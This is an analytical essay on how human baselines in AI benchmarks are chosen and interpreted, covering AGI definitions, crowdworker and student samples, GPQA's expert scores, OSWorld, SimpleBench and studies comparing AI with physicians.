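Real scores are related, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. One way to produce such scores is to draw eleven random numbers for each person from the same bell curve, one for each of the ten faculties and one spare. Subtracting the spare number from each of the other ten gives the person's scores. Any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, because half of the variation in each comes from the spare number they share.

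A person is then above the median on a faculty when that faculty's number is larger than the spare number. They are above the median on all ten only if the spare number is the smallest of the eleven. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest, so this happens to 1 person in 11. By the same reasoning, a person is equally likely to be above the median on any number of faculties from zero to ten.

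| Above the median on | Unrelated scores | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6 of 10 | 38% of people | 45% |
| At least 9 of 10 | 1.1% | 18% |
| All 10 | 0.1% | 9% |

So the number of tasks required can matter as much as the choice of people. If "most" tasks meant six out of ten, nearly half of people could meet the standard, but at least nine in ten would fail if it were "all" tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* does not set the required share, but suggests it would be very high, though below 100%.

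In DeepMind's framework, a system below the median on even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses". By this calculation, with correlations of 0.5 between faculties, the same description would fit 10 of every 11 people in the sample. With the same correlations, only about 1 person in 100,000 would match a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, compared with 1 in 100 on any single faculty.

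The profiles are still useful because they show weaknesses that a single number would hide. But "above the human median on everything" describes an unusually well-rounded person, and an AI system can miss that standard in a way that no person would. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. It would be misleading to call such a system either average or below average.

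### Has human-level intelligence already arrived?

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) argues that it does. The paper informally defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and says that critics demand more of AI than they would of a person.

Johnson, writing for the University of California, argues that general intelligence needs both breadth, or ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance within them. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no individual has either. Nor does it require thinking like a human or exceeding human abilities. Johnson also argues that since we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, we should judge AI the same way. Chen concludes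 of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

The evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In that test, a machine tries to pass as a person in a text conversation. In a March 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models of early 2026 met the requirements of the first two tiers.

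Each tier compares AI with different people. Almost any adult would pass the first. The second combines domain experts with olympiad medallists, who are top performers, and hardly anyone who has ever lived would pass the third. This ordering works well for people, because someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also follow a recipe and remember yesterday's conversation. The inference is much weaker for AI, as GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory shows, so a system that passes the expert tier may still be unable to do some things an ordinary adult can.

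Using individual people as the standard also makes many objections easy to answer. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several replies by Chen and colleagues. They answer the objection that AI has no body with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They answer the objection that AI makes things up by saying that people have false memories. They answer the objection that AI needs far more data than a child by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery is as good as one who took one.

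Each reply is reasonable on its own, but each compares the system with a different person. Nearly every limitation of an AI system is shared by some intelligent person, but nobody has all of them, so these examples don't show that something with all of them would still be generally intelligent. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument. A fixed reference group would avoid the problem, because the system would have to match the same people on every ability.

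One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) complained that the argument sets a low standard where that helps its conclusion. On this argument, AI need not match number theorists at number theory, because nobody masters every discipline. The commenter objected that AI has far more data, memory and energy than any person, and would compare it with a human who had similar resources. No such human exists, so nobody could measure that baseline. Another commenter thought peak human intelligence would be a reasonable standard, and a third said AI had reached human level more than two years earlier.

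On Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues seem to shift their definition of general intelligence. They begin with almost everything a human can do, but when critics mention tasks that involve moving and handling things, they call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. Story finds this puzzling because they had defined general intelligence by reference to humans. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, similarly objects that they move from general intelligence to AGI as if the two were the same.

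Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that good test results are weak evidence of flexible ability in unfamiliar situations. (Marcus is also a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*.) They describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often gave the same final ratings as people, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently. If so, comparing only the final answers would have missed this difference, which matters a good deal to anyone relying on the models.

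Some of their other evidence has dated quickly. They describe the models of the time as brittle and inconsistent outside curated tests. By November 2026, Mollick found that Fable 5.2 was still uneven, but no longer because of simple errors or hallucinations. It built a website about a famously hard literature course, a job Mollick thought would have taken people months, and checks found no major errors. But the first version was joyless and the second was childish, and the model identified neither problem on its own. In this respect it still falls short of a good human editor, though perhaps not of the average adult.

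Other objections apply whichever people AI is compared with. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for their behaviour, whereas we can already explain language models' behaviour by how they work. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for what it does. That standard seems too strict. Even a very clever program's behaviour always follows from its mechanism, so no program could meet the standard. It would also imply that people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscience ever explained the brain completely.

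The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a stronger version of the point on Daily Nous. In principle, an enormous table that listed a suitable reply to every possible message could pass any text-based test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin concludes that behaviour is evidence of intelligence only given what else we know about how the behaviour was produced. If that is right, no human baseline can settle whether AI is intelligent, but a baseline can still show what AI can do, and claims about jobs, science and risk mostly depend on that.

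### A scale for the whole world

Romero and colleagues propose a different way to avoid arguing over which adults count, which is to use everybody. Their scale rates the difficulty of a question by how many of the world's people could answer it. (The common scale for models and groups rates it by how much models struggle.) If p is the share of the world's population that would succeed, the difficulty level L is

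L = −log_B(p)

Each extra level divides the number of people who succeed by the base, B. With a base of 10, everyone can do a level 0 task, one person in ten can do a level 1 task and one in a hundred can do a level 2 task. If 5% of people would answer a question correctly, its level is −log₁₀(0.05), or about 1.3.

The scale covers 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, and the researchers found that they need different bases. The estimated bases range from about 1.3 for spatial reasoning to 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes. With the estimated base of 5.1 for knowledge, the same 5% question would be at level 1.8. The researchers' figures suggest that current AI is further ahead of people on knowledge than on other abilities.

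Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so the researchers had to estimate p. They took success rates from five existing tests and used language models to convert them into estimates for all people. In one example, 19% of 15-year-olds in PISA, an international school assessment, correctly worked out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The prompt contains the question, a description of the students and a request to estimate what percentage of all people would succeed, considering age, health, access to schooling, forgetting and mental decline. The question would be at level 0.7 on the base-10 scale if the estimate stayed at 19%, and at 1.3 if it fell to 5%.

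The researchers checked the method on cases where they knew the right answer. They gave a model the success rate of one subgroup, such as men or people from a single country, and asked it to predict the rate for everyone who took the test. They tried five models, including GPT-5 Chat and DeepSeek V3.1. For comparison, the table includes the errors from the simplest alternative to a model, which is to use the subgroup's own success rate as the estimate.

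| Test | Average error, five models | Average error, unadjusted | Correlation, five models | Correlation, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR (reasoning puzzles) | 3.0–4.3 points | 6.8 points | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS (school maths and science) | 12.1–16.4 points | 12.9 points | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, all five models' adjusted figures had clearly smaller errors than the unadjusted figures. On TIMSS, three of the five had larger errors, and all five indicated less accurately which questions people found harder. The comparison is not exact, because the unadjusted results appear to be averages over countries, while the models' results pool the countries. Even so, it gives no reason to think that the models' adjustments help on TIMSS.

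Romero and colleagues regard the TIMSS results as a gap that better models and more data can plausibly close. They also compared results across countries. The correlation was about 0.59 for a group that included the United States, England, Australia and Ireland, but about 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia. Average errors were similar, at 14 and 15 points. The models' estimates of success rates were therefore about equally far off in both groups, but in the second they were almost no help in identifying which questions were hard.

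They argue from this pattern that the method's errors aren't random, because it works where a population resembles the one behind the models' training data. That is true but not very reassuring, since the reason to extrapolate is to include people whom existing tests leave out, and most of them live outside the English-speaking countries where the method works best.

The good result on ICAR doesn't settle the matter either. The original sample had nearly 97,000 people from 199 countries, but about three quarters lived in the United States, most were students and the average age was 26. Predicting this sample's results from those of its men or its younger members is far easier than predicting the results of all humanity.

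The models' estimates of how the world's population would do also differ. On ICAR, these estimates differed from the test-takers' results by an average of 17 percentage points for one model and 34 for another. Nobody knows the true figures for the world, so these gaps can't be counted as errors. But if half the test-takers got a question right, and the two models' estimates for the world were 17 and 34 points lower, the question would be at level 0.5 for one model and 0.8 for the other.

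### Western and educated samples

Psychologists call the people they most often study WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The easily recruited people behind many AI baselines are often WEIRD too. More representative samples are hard to find. None of the five sources that Romero and colleagues used represents the world's adults, and neither do crowdworkers. Two of the sources consist of schoolchildren, one of British adults aged 40 to 69, and one of 189 residents of the United States and the United Kingdom. The fifth, ICAR, includes many American students.

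A truly global sample would not be neutral either. The world's population includes babies and people with dementia, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that its performance may be easier for AI to match than that of a sample of healthy, educated people. This matters less if the population is used only to set the units of the scale, as they intend, because you can then place any group, such as nurses or Finnish adults, on that scale. But it matters much more if someone reports that a system has beaten "the average human", because including infants makes the average easier to beat.

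For most purposes, the adults of a stated country are a better reference group than humanity as a whole, because researchers can draw a representative sample of them and readers know roughly who they are. However, the result holds only for that country, and a translated test may be harder or easier elsewhere.

### What average adults can stand for

Average adults are the right comparison for abilities that nearly everyone needs, such as understanding a letter from a landlord, learning the layout of a new building or remembering what a friend said last week. It is informative when a system does worse than average adults on one of these abilities, because almost every job and most of daily life depend on them. According to *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system has not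 reached a given level.

Beating average adults is less informative, particularly in specialised subjects. The median adult can't draft a contract or read an X-ray, so a system can be far better than them at both and still be no use to a law firm or a hospital. It can also have the ordinary abilities of an adult but lack the training for any particular job. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this limit. They describe their measure as being about human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and do not offer it as a direct predictor of automation.

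## What do crowdworkers and students stand for?

Crowdworkers and students supply many of the human scores that AI developers compare their systems with, mainly because researchers can reach them quickly and cheaply. Neither group represents people in general. Crowdworkers are literate adults with a computer who are used to answering questions on a screen. Students are mostly young and well educated, and often new to the work that a test imitates.

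Crowdworkers and students appeal to researchers largely because they are cheap. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests AI agents on finding information online and organising it in documents, has no controlled human baseline. The paper estimates that each of its 110 tasks would take a person about three hours. Hiring one crowdworker per task at $15 an hour would therefore cost $4,950 before platform fees, while specialists charging $100 an hour would cost $33,000.

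### Crowdworkers on hard and easy tests

MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, has two human scores about 55 points apart. Crowdworkers got 34.5% right, and its creators estimated that experts would get 89.8%, according to the list of human baselines that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab compiled for its scale. Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing earns 25% on average. If the crowdworkers guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to about one question in eight.

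A model that scored between the two figures was above human level by the lower one and below it by the higher one. Models have since passed both, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports scores above 90%.

The crowdworkers' score may be a fair estimate for adults who have never studied the subjects, which in law or medicine is most adults. It does not show how well law or medical students would do. Nobody is an expert in all 57 subjects, so the expert figure presumably describes many specialists, each answering questions in their own field.

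On other tests in the lab's list, crowdworkers did far better:

| Test | What it asks | Crowdworkers' score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions from 57 subjects | 34.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Visual puzzles | 77% |
| ScienceQA | School science questions | 88.4% |
| WinoGrande | Whom or what a word in a sentence refers to | 94% (majority vote) |
| HellaSwag | How an everyday scene is likely to continue | 95.6% (majority vote) |

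The scores are not strictly comparable, because a majority vote is usually more accurate than one person's answer. The ScienceQA workers also had at least a high-school education and had passed some practice questions, so they represent people who can already answer questions of that kind. But these differences are too small to explain a range of 61 points. Crowdworkers score close to the maximum on tests that require only ordinary language and experience, and not far above chance on tests that require years of study.

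### Students who had never used the software

OSWorld tests computer use with 369 tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document or filling in blank cells in a spreadsheet. For *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked computer science students to attempt every task. The students had basic computer skills but had not used the programs before, which included LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office, and the image editor GIMP. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, or 267 out of 369, which suggests that the score counts one attempt at each.

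The students completed 85% of the tasks that took them under a minute and 81% of those that took one to three minutes, but only 50% of those that took longer. Inexperience probably explains part of this drop. Epoch AI, which reviewed the test, expects that many of the slow attempts took longer because the students were learning an unfamiliar program. If practised users completed the slow tasks as often as the students completed the faster ones, they would score about 83% overall.

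That estimate is very rough. It could be too low, because practised users would presumably also do better on the quick tasks, or too high, because some tasks were faulty and nobody could reliably complete them. Xie and colleagues did not analyse why the students failed, so the effect of inexperience is unknown.

The students don't represent office workers well either. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands instead of clicking, and computer science students are probably better at this than most office staff. Other tasks depend on knowing how people normally lay out documents. One is to align text boxes on three slides, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the instruction was clear enough to follow. Reviewers who were more familiar with the usual standards for slides, images or code were generally less likely to find such an instruction hopelessly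 ambiguous. Someone who makes slides every week might therefore do better than the students on these tasks, but worse on the terminal tasks.

### When models passed "human performance"

Models overtook the students in early 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported a score of 75.0%, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". A footnote cites the 2024 paper for the human figure, but the announcement does not mention that the humans were students or that the software was new to them. The Next Web (2026) repeated the comparison the same day, 5 March. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 72.7%, according to heise online's *GPT-5.4*.

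GPT-5.4's 2.6-point lead over the students amounts to about ten tasks, but the students took the original version of OSWorld and GPT-5.4 took a repaired one. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the OSWorld team addressed more than 300 reported problems, including unclear instructions and correct solutions that the scoring rejected. It kept the original study's human score of about 72% and did not report a new one. If the repairs had turned ten of the students' 102 failures into successes, GPT-5.4 would have had no lead.

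Later models beat the students by a wider margin. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%, which is good evidence that models complete short desktop tasks more reliably than computer science students who are new to the software. It is weaker evidence about office workers, who differ from the students in ways that could raise or lower their score. We don't know whether the model beats people who use these programs every day, because their score could be close to 83% or well above it.

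Recent work still uses the students' score as a general human figure. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast AI agents use computers, marks 72.36% on its charts as a human reference. *OS-Omni* (2026), a newer test, cites the same score as "human accuracy". It also reports that people took 201 seconds on average to complete its own tasks, 1.8 times OSWorld's 112 seconds. But the 201 seconds is a mean and the 112 seconds is a median. A few very slow attempts raise a mean much more than a median, so the real difference may be smaller.

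XLANG Lab released a successor in June 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 much longer tasks, such as filing an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records. The reference group has moved from beginners to skilled people, and the comparison is now mainly the time they would need, with a median of about 1.6 hours. These times are partly annotators' estimates.

When the test came out, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% with partial credit on the tasks that work offline, according to OpenAI. That score is unrelated to the students' nearly identical 72.4% on the old test.

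### Nine people on SimpleBench

SimpleBench consists of 213 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many with a trick in the wording. Its human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people without specialist knowledge, a sample that SimpleBench's website describes as small. The nine answered only some of the questions, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, and 25 each, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a browser company. That would make 225 answers in total, so the true average for people like them could plausibly be five points higher or lower, even if all nine were equally able.

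This uncertainty did not matter while models were far behind. An early version of the website compared the nine people with OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 41.7%. That was 42 points below the people, a gap much too large to be explained by who took part. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 81.9%, according to Doroshenko's newsletter. Tabbit's copy of the September leaderboard shows Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%. The website used to describe SimpleBench as a test where everyday human reasoning "still surpasses" the best models, but now shows those two words crossed out.

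Removing the claim was right, but the opposite claim would need more evidence. Fable 5.1 leads by only 2.9 points, and a different nine people could easily have scored above 86.6%. The participants seem a reasonable choice, because the questions require only fluent English and some common sense. SimpleBench mainly needs more participants, whereas testing more beginners on OSWorld would only give a more precise score for beginners.

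### What an easily recruited sample can show

The best argument for testing whoever is available is that benchmark designers often only want to show that people can do the task. If a few students or colleagues succeed, that shows it can be done, regardless of whom they represent.

Many human baselines for vision tests seem to serve this purpose. Kang and colleagues audited 101 papers and found that 40 of the 49 human baselines were above 70%, and that the papers often used the high score to argue that the benchmark was worth having. The audit covered the number of people and the viewing conditions but not the people's education or occupation, so we can't tell from it how many baselines came from students or crowdworkers.

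A score collected to show that a task is possible can be a poor estimate of how well people usually do. The published human accuracy on V*, a test of finding small details in large images, is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants got 60.6% on a sample of the questions, even with unlimited time and only two answers to choose from. Part of the gap is probably due to the display, which did not let participants zoom in. Kang and colleagues don't fault the original researchers, who only meant to show that the task was solvable. A model that scored 90% on V* would be below human level by the published figure but far above it by the new one.

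Kang and colleagues recruited 133 of their 153 participants online. This seems fine for most questions about photographs, because nearly any adult with normal eyesight can see whether a cup is on a table. Training helps little with such tasks, so crowdworkers can represent adults in general without distorting the result much.

Inexperienced people can also be a safe comparison on harder tasks if the claim is that AI is behind. In 2024 the best model completed 12.24% of OSWorld's tasks and the students completed 72.36%. Practised users would presumably have beaten the students, so the model would have looked even further behind against them. By 2026 people were using the same baseline to claim that AI was ahead, and the students' inexperience made the models look better than they would have against practised users.

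Another reason to keep beginners as a reference group is that many people who ask an AI system for help are beginners. Someone who has never opened GIMP and wants a green background behind a photograph is in much the same position as the students, so a system that beats the students is probably worth using for them. An employer who wants to know whether the system can replace a graphic designer learns very little from the same score, because the designer's advantage comes from years of practice that the students didn't have.

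The same problem applies to knowledge. A score of 60% on MMLU would be far above the crowdworkers' 34.5%, but it would not show that a model knew more medicine than a doctor or even a second-year medical student. Adding more crowdworkers would not help, because the sample would still lack people who have studied the subject.

### Crowdworkers with work experience

Researchers can screen crowdworkers to get a sample closer to the group they want. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) tests how language models handle conflicts between a company rule and a business goal. In one scenario, a large customer threatens to cancel unless the company builds a custom feature, which its rules forbid. The model can follow the rule, break it or refer the decision to a superior. For the human baseline, the researchers recruited crowdworkers aged 23 or over with work experience, excluding students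 and full-time homemakers, and had seven of them judge each of the 1,200 scenarios.

Screening for work experience makes sense, because people who have never had a job may not know how strictly companies apply their rules. But it does not make the sample representative of the people who make such decisions. The scenarios cover hiring, customer support, advertising and finance, and the stated requirements did not include experience in any of these fields. A delivery driver with no other work experience could therefore take part and decide whether to bend a rule in finance.

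In the study's main result, the more advanced models mostly chose as the crowdworkers did, except when breaking the rule would bring a personal benefit such as a bonus or promotion. In those cases the crowdworkers were susceptible to the temptation, while the models tended to stick to the rule. Kawarada and colleagues present this as a difference between models and humans. It may be one, but finance staff whose employers train them to refuse such incentives might have answered more like the models.

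The scenarios in *GAIN* have no correct answers, so the human baseline records what these particular people would do rather than how well they perform. On MMLU, a higher score is better, and replacing crowdworkers with doctors would raise the human score on the medical questions. Replacing the people in *GAIN* with finance managers could move the human answers in either direction, and we can't know which without asking them.

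## Who counts as an expert?

Researchers who want knowledgeable people usually recruit "experts", but they use the word for different people. An expert can be someone with a credential, such as a doctorate or a medical licence, someone who works on exactly what the test covers, or someone who has already performed very well at it. An AI system can outperform one of these groups and do worse than another.

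### Credentials, subfields and high performance

A credential is weak evidence of how well a person will do on a particular test. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models in Dermatological Diagnosis*, Yamamura, Fujii and colleagues (2025) gave 11 board-certified dermatologists the same 30 cases. The weakest diagnosed 43% of them correctly and the best 90%. Luck explains only part of this range. If all 11 had been equally able, chance would have produced a standard deviation of at most about 9 percentage points, but the actual one was 15. Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, which was better than the average dermatologist in the study but worse than the best.

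Credentials also cover a much wider range of subjects than most tests do. A dermatologist who mainly treats acne may hardly ever see a leiomyosarcoma, a rare tumour that only 2 of the 11 recognised. Similarly, few people who pass the bar exam know much about, say, shipping contracts.

*TasteVal* is stricter about the subfield, since all its experts had done research related to their tasks. They had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Those employers are selective, so the experts had probably also performed well in the past, although nobody appears to have tested them beforehand.

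People can perform at a high level without a credential. For FrontierScience, a science benchmark from OpenAI, olympiad medallists wrote one set of questions and PhD-level scientists wrote the other. The science olympiads are contests for school students, so the medallists showed exceptional ability before they had a degree.

Whether AI has reached "expert level" also depends on whether it is compared with a typical expert or the best one. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described the o1 model as competitive with human experts on MMMU, a set of college-level questions that combine text and images. The model scored 78.2%. The best human expert's score is 88.6%, and according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the leading model was still 0.4 points below that in February 2026.

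In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state the field and the education or professional experience of any expert sample. They argue that without these details, outsiders can't interpret a claim that a model matches experts. But a developer could supply all of them and still leave readers unsure how good the experts were. Publishing the range of individual scores, as Yamamura and colleagues did, helps readers judge this.

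### Who wrote and answered GPQA

GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, released in November 2023. Its designers wanted questions that a web search would not answer. People with doctoral-level training in each subject wrote the questions. Two other experts in the subject and three skilled non-experts from other fields then tried each one.

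*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the experts got 65% right and the non-experts, who could search the web, got 34%. The experts' score rises to 74% if we disregard clear mistakes they recognised afterwards.

The experts knew the answer to just over half of the GPQA questions and the non-experts to about one in eight, after the same allowance for guessing as on MMLU, which also has four options per question. Web access and a good education were therefore a poor substitute for training in the subject. This is a problem for the label "PhD-level", which developers often attach to GPQA results, because a physicist with a doctorate is an expert on the physics questions but a non-expert on the biology ones.

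### Two expert scores for the same questions

Most published AI results use only the hardest 198 questions, a subset called GPQA Diamond. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a question qualified only if expert validators answered it correctly and at most one of the three non-experts did.

The original expert validators scored 81.2% on this subset, the figure Stanford HAI uses. In 2024, OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs, who scored just under 70%, according to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

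The most likely reason for the difference is that the subset was selected partly on the basis of the original validators' answers. A question that a validator got right by luck was more likely to be included than one the same person got wrong by bad luck. OpenAI's experts had no such advantage, because the questions were already fixed.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose every question in GPQA were equally hard, so that any expert had a 65% chance of getting it right and any non-expert a 34% chance. The researchers keep a question only if both experts and at most one of the three non-experts get it right. The chance that at most one non-expert does so is

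0.66³ + 3 × 0.34 × 0.66² = 0.29 + 0.44 = 0.73

The first term is the chance that all three are wrong, and the second is the chance that exactly one is right. On the questions the rule keeps, the non-experts' recorded score is a third of 0.44 divided by 0.73, or about 20%. The experts' recorded score is 100%, because the rule removed every question that either of them got wrong.

| | All questions | Kept questions, same people | Kept questions, new people |
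|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 65% | 100% | 65% |
| Non-experts | 34% | 20% | 34% |
| Gap | 31 points | 80 points | 31 points |

The gap between experts and non-experts grows from 31 points to 80, although the kept questions are no different from the discarded ones. New people would score the same as before the selection. The non-experts' recorded score of 20% is below the 25% expected from guessing, which is a typical sign that someone chose the questions based on how people answered them.

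Real questions do differ in difficulty, so selection also finds some that really are easier for experts and harder for everyone else. OpenAI's experts scored about 5 points more on Diamond than the original experts did on the full set, while the original experts' own score rose by 16 points from the full set to Diamond. This suggests that roughly two thirds of the rise came from the selection itself. The estimate assumes that both groups were equally good and worked equally hard, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how many people took part, what they earned or whether each answered only questions in their own subject.

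The selection rule must also have been looser than it is usually described. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* says both experts had to answer each question correctly, but then their score would have been 100%, and it was 81.2%. If at least one of the two was right on every question, both were right on about 62% of them. Presumably the researchers also accepted some questions that an expert got wrong but later agreed had a correct answer.

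The lower figure is fairer for comparisons with AI, because models played no part in choosing the questions and the people they are compared with shouldn't have either. But a low expert score also helps a developer show that its model is ahead of experts, so there is good reason to want more details about how OpenAI tested its experts.

### When models passed the experts

AI passed the experts on Diamond about three months earlier if the experts' score is 70% rather than 81.2%. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that o1, which scored 77.3%, was the first model to surpass human experts. Stanford HAI, which uses the higher figure, names OpenAI's o3 as the first, with 87.7% in late 2024.

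Even against the lower figure, o1's lead came mostly from physics, where it scored 92.8%, compared with 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. If the experts scored about 70% in each subject, o1 was ahead only in physics. OpenAI also cautioned that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

The best models of 2026 score above both expert figures, so the choice between them no longer matters for those models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers out of 198. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because so many score close to the maximum. The choice still matters for weaker and older models. Of the 138 entries on Vals AI's final list, 30 lie between 70% and 81.2%, so whether they outscore the human experts depends on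 which figure is used.

Artificial Analysis gives a third figure for PhD experts on Diamond, 65%, and puts skilled non-experts at 34%, but both scores come from the full question set. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's score with the 65% therefore overstates its lead over the original validators by 16 points.

### Physicians in training and after it

Doctors keep training for years after they qualify, and studies of AI diagnosis often group them by stage of training. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) combined 83 studies from June 2018 to June 2024. The AI models made the right diagnosis 52.1% of the time on average. Non-expert physicians were 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the models, and expert physicians were 15.8 points more accurate.

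Takita and colleagues counted trainees and residents (doctors still training in a specialty) as non-experts and everyone past that stage as experts. Because this definition depends on credentials, a doctor who finished training last month counts as an expert, as does one with thirty years of practice. So would a generalist faced with a rare eye disease. The label "non-expert" can also understate what residents know, because they have medical degrees and treat patients every day. GPQA counted even PhD students as experts, and by that standard most of these "non-experts" would qualify.

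The two headline numbers are also less directly comparable than they look, because the experts and non-experts mostly diagnosed different patients. Only 17 of the 83 studies tested any physicians. Eight of these tested only experts, six tested only non-experts, and three tested both. Those three were all in radiology, with 32, 106 and 150 cases. Takita and colleagues adjusted for differences such as medical specialty and question format, but had no measure of how difficult each study's cases were. If the studies of non-experts used cases that were harder for both the doctors and the AI, this could have changed the gap between the two.

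With so few studies, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for non-experts runs from 14.5 points in the models' favour to 15.7 points in the physicians' favour, so "level with non-experts" means only that the studies found no clear difference. For experts, the interval runs from 4.4 to 27.1 points in the physicians' favour, which is reasonably good evidence that the AI of the time was behind fully trained doctors. The evidence that the two groups of doctors differed is weaker. The physicians' lead over the AI was 15.2 points larger for experts than for non-experts, but the margin of error on that difference is nearly 19 points if the two estimates are independent.

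The studies also tested a mixture of AI models. GPT-4 appeared in 54 of them and the much weaker GPT-3.5 in 40. Both were significantly worse than expert physicians. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly worse, but only two studies had tested GPT-4o and four Claude 3 Opus, so this could easily reflect a lack of data. Takita and colleagues rated 76% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, often because the test was small or the cases might have been in the models' training data. Restricting the analysis to the better studies made little difference.

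### Newer models against fully trained doctors

Later results look much better for AI, even against doctors whom Takita and colleagues would count as experts. In the study by Yamamura and colleagues, dermatologists averaged 65.4%, compared with 70% for ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro and 80% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference between the models and the doctors was not statistically significant, as might be expected with only three models and 11 doctors.

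The doctors and the models received the same file on each patient, with a medical history, examination findings, photographs, tissue images and test results. Yamamura and colleagues don't report how long the doctors had or whether they could look anything up. The models were also told to answer as a "top-class" Japanese dermatologist.

Results varied widely between cases, which the average scores don't show. All three models missed a mole that 7 of the 11 dermatologists recognised, and a case of pellagra, a vitamin deficiency, that 8 recognised. But all three diagnosed a rare inherited blistering disease that only 2 dermatologists identified. A clinic that mostly sees moles and one that mostly sees rare diseases could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same results.

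In April 2026, the journal *Science* published experiments with an early version of o1, led by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The table shows the results as the magazine *Reason* reported them.

| Task | Doctors | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| List possible diagnoses for case studies | About 30% | 78% |
| Choose the next steps in five written cases | 34% | 89% |
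| Diagnose emergency patients on arrival | 50.0% and 55.3% | 67.1% |

The emergency scores come from just two doctors, both attending physicians, meaning they had finished training and supervised others. Two other attending physicians judged the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. The description "expert attending physicians" gives the doctors' career stage but not their specialty. For a claim about emergency medicine, it matters whether they work in an emergency department, because much of that job is diagnosing patients from the few facts available on arrival.

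Neither study reports scores for trainees on the same cases, so neither can show whether the gap Takita and colleagues found between trainees and experts has changed. Trainees would presumably have been further behind the AI than the fully trained doctors were. All of these models date from 2024, and the best current ones would probably do better.

### Do unfamiliar tests hold experts back?

A common objection to results like these is that experts do worse on a test than at work. Doctors normally see the patient, ask follow-up questions, order tests and consult colleagues. If a researcher gives them a page of text and asks for a diagnosis, their score may understate what they can do.

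In one experiment, 20 primary care physicians and AMIE, a medical AI system, held consultations by text chat with actors who played patients. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialist physicians and the actors rated it higher on most measures, including empathy. Chatbots work only by text chat, but few doctors examine patients that way. Berghea, Berghea and colleagues (2025) describe this experiment in their review of the field, *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*. They conclude that standardised scenarios favour AI, while realistic conditions favour experienced doctors. They also find that AI compares better with trainees and family doctors than with specialists. But the studies they compared used different doctors, models and cases, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the format.

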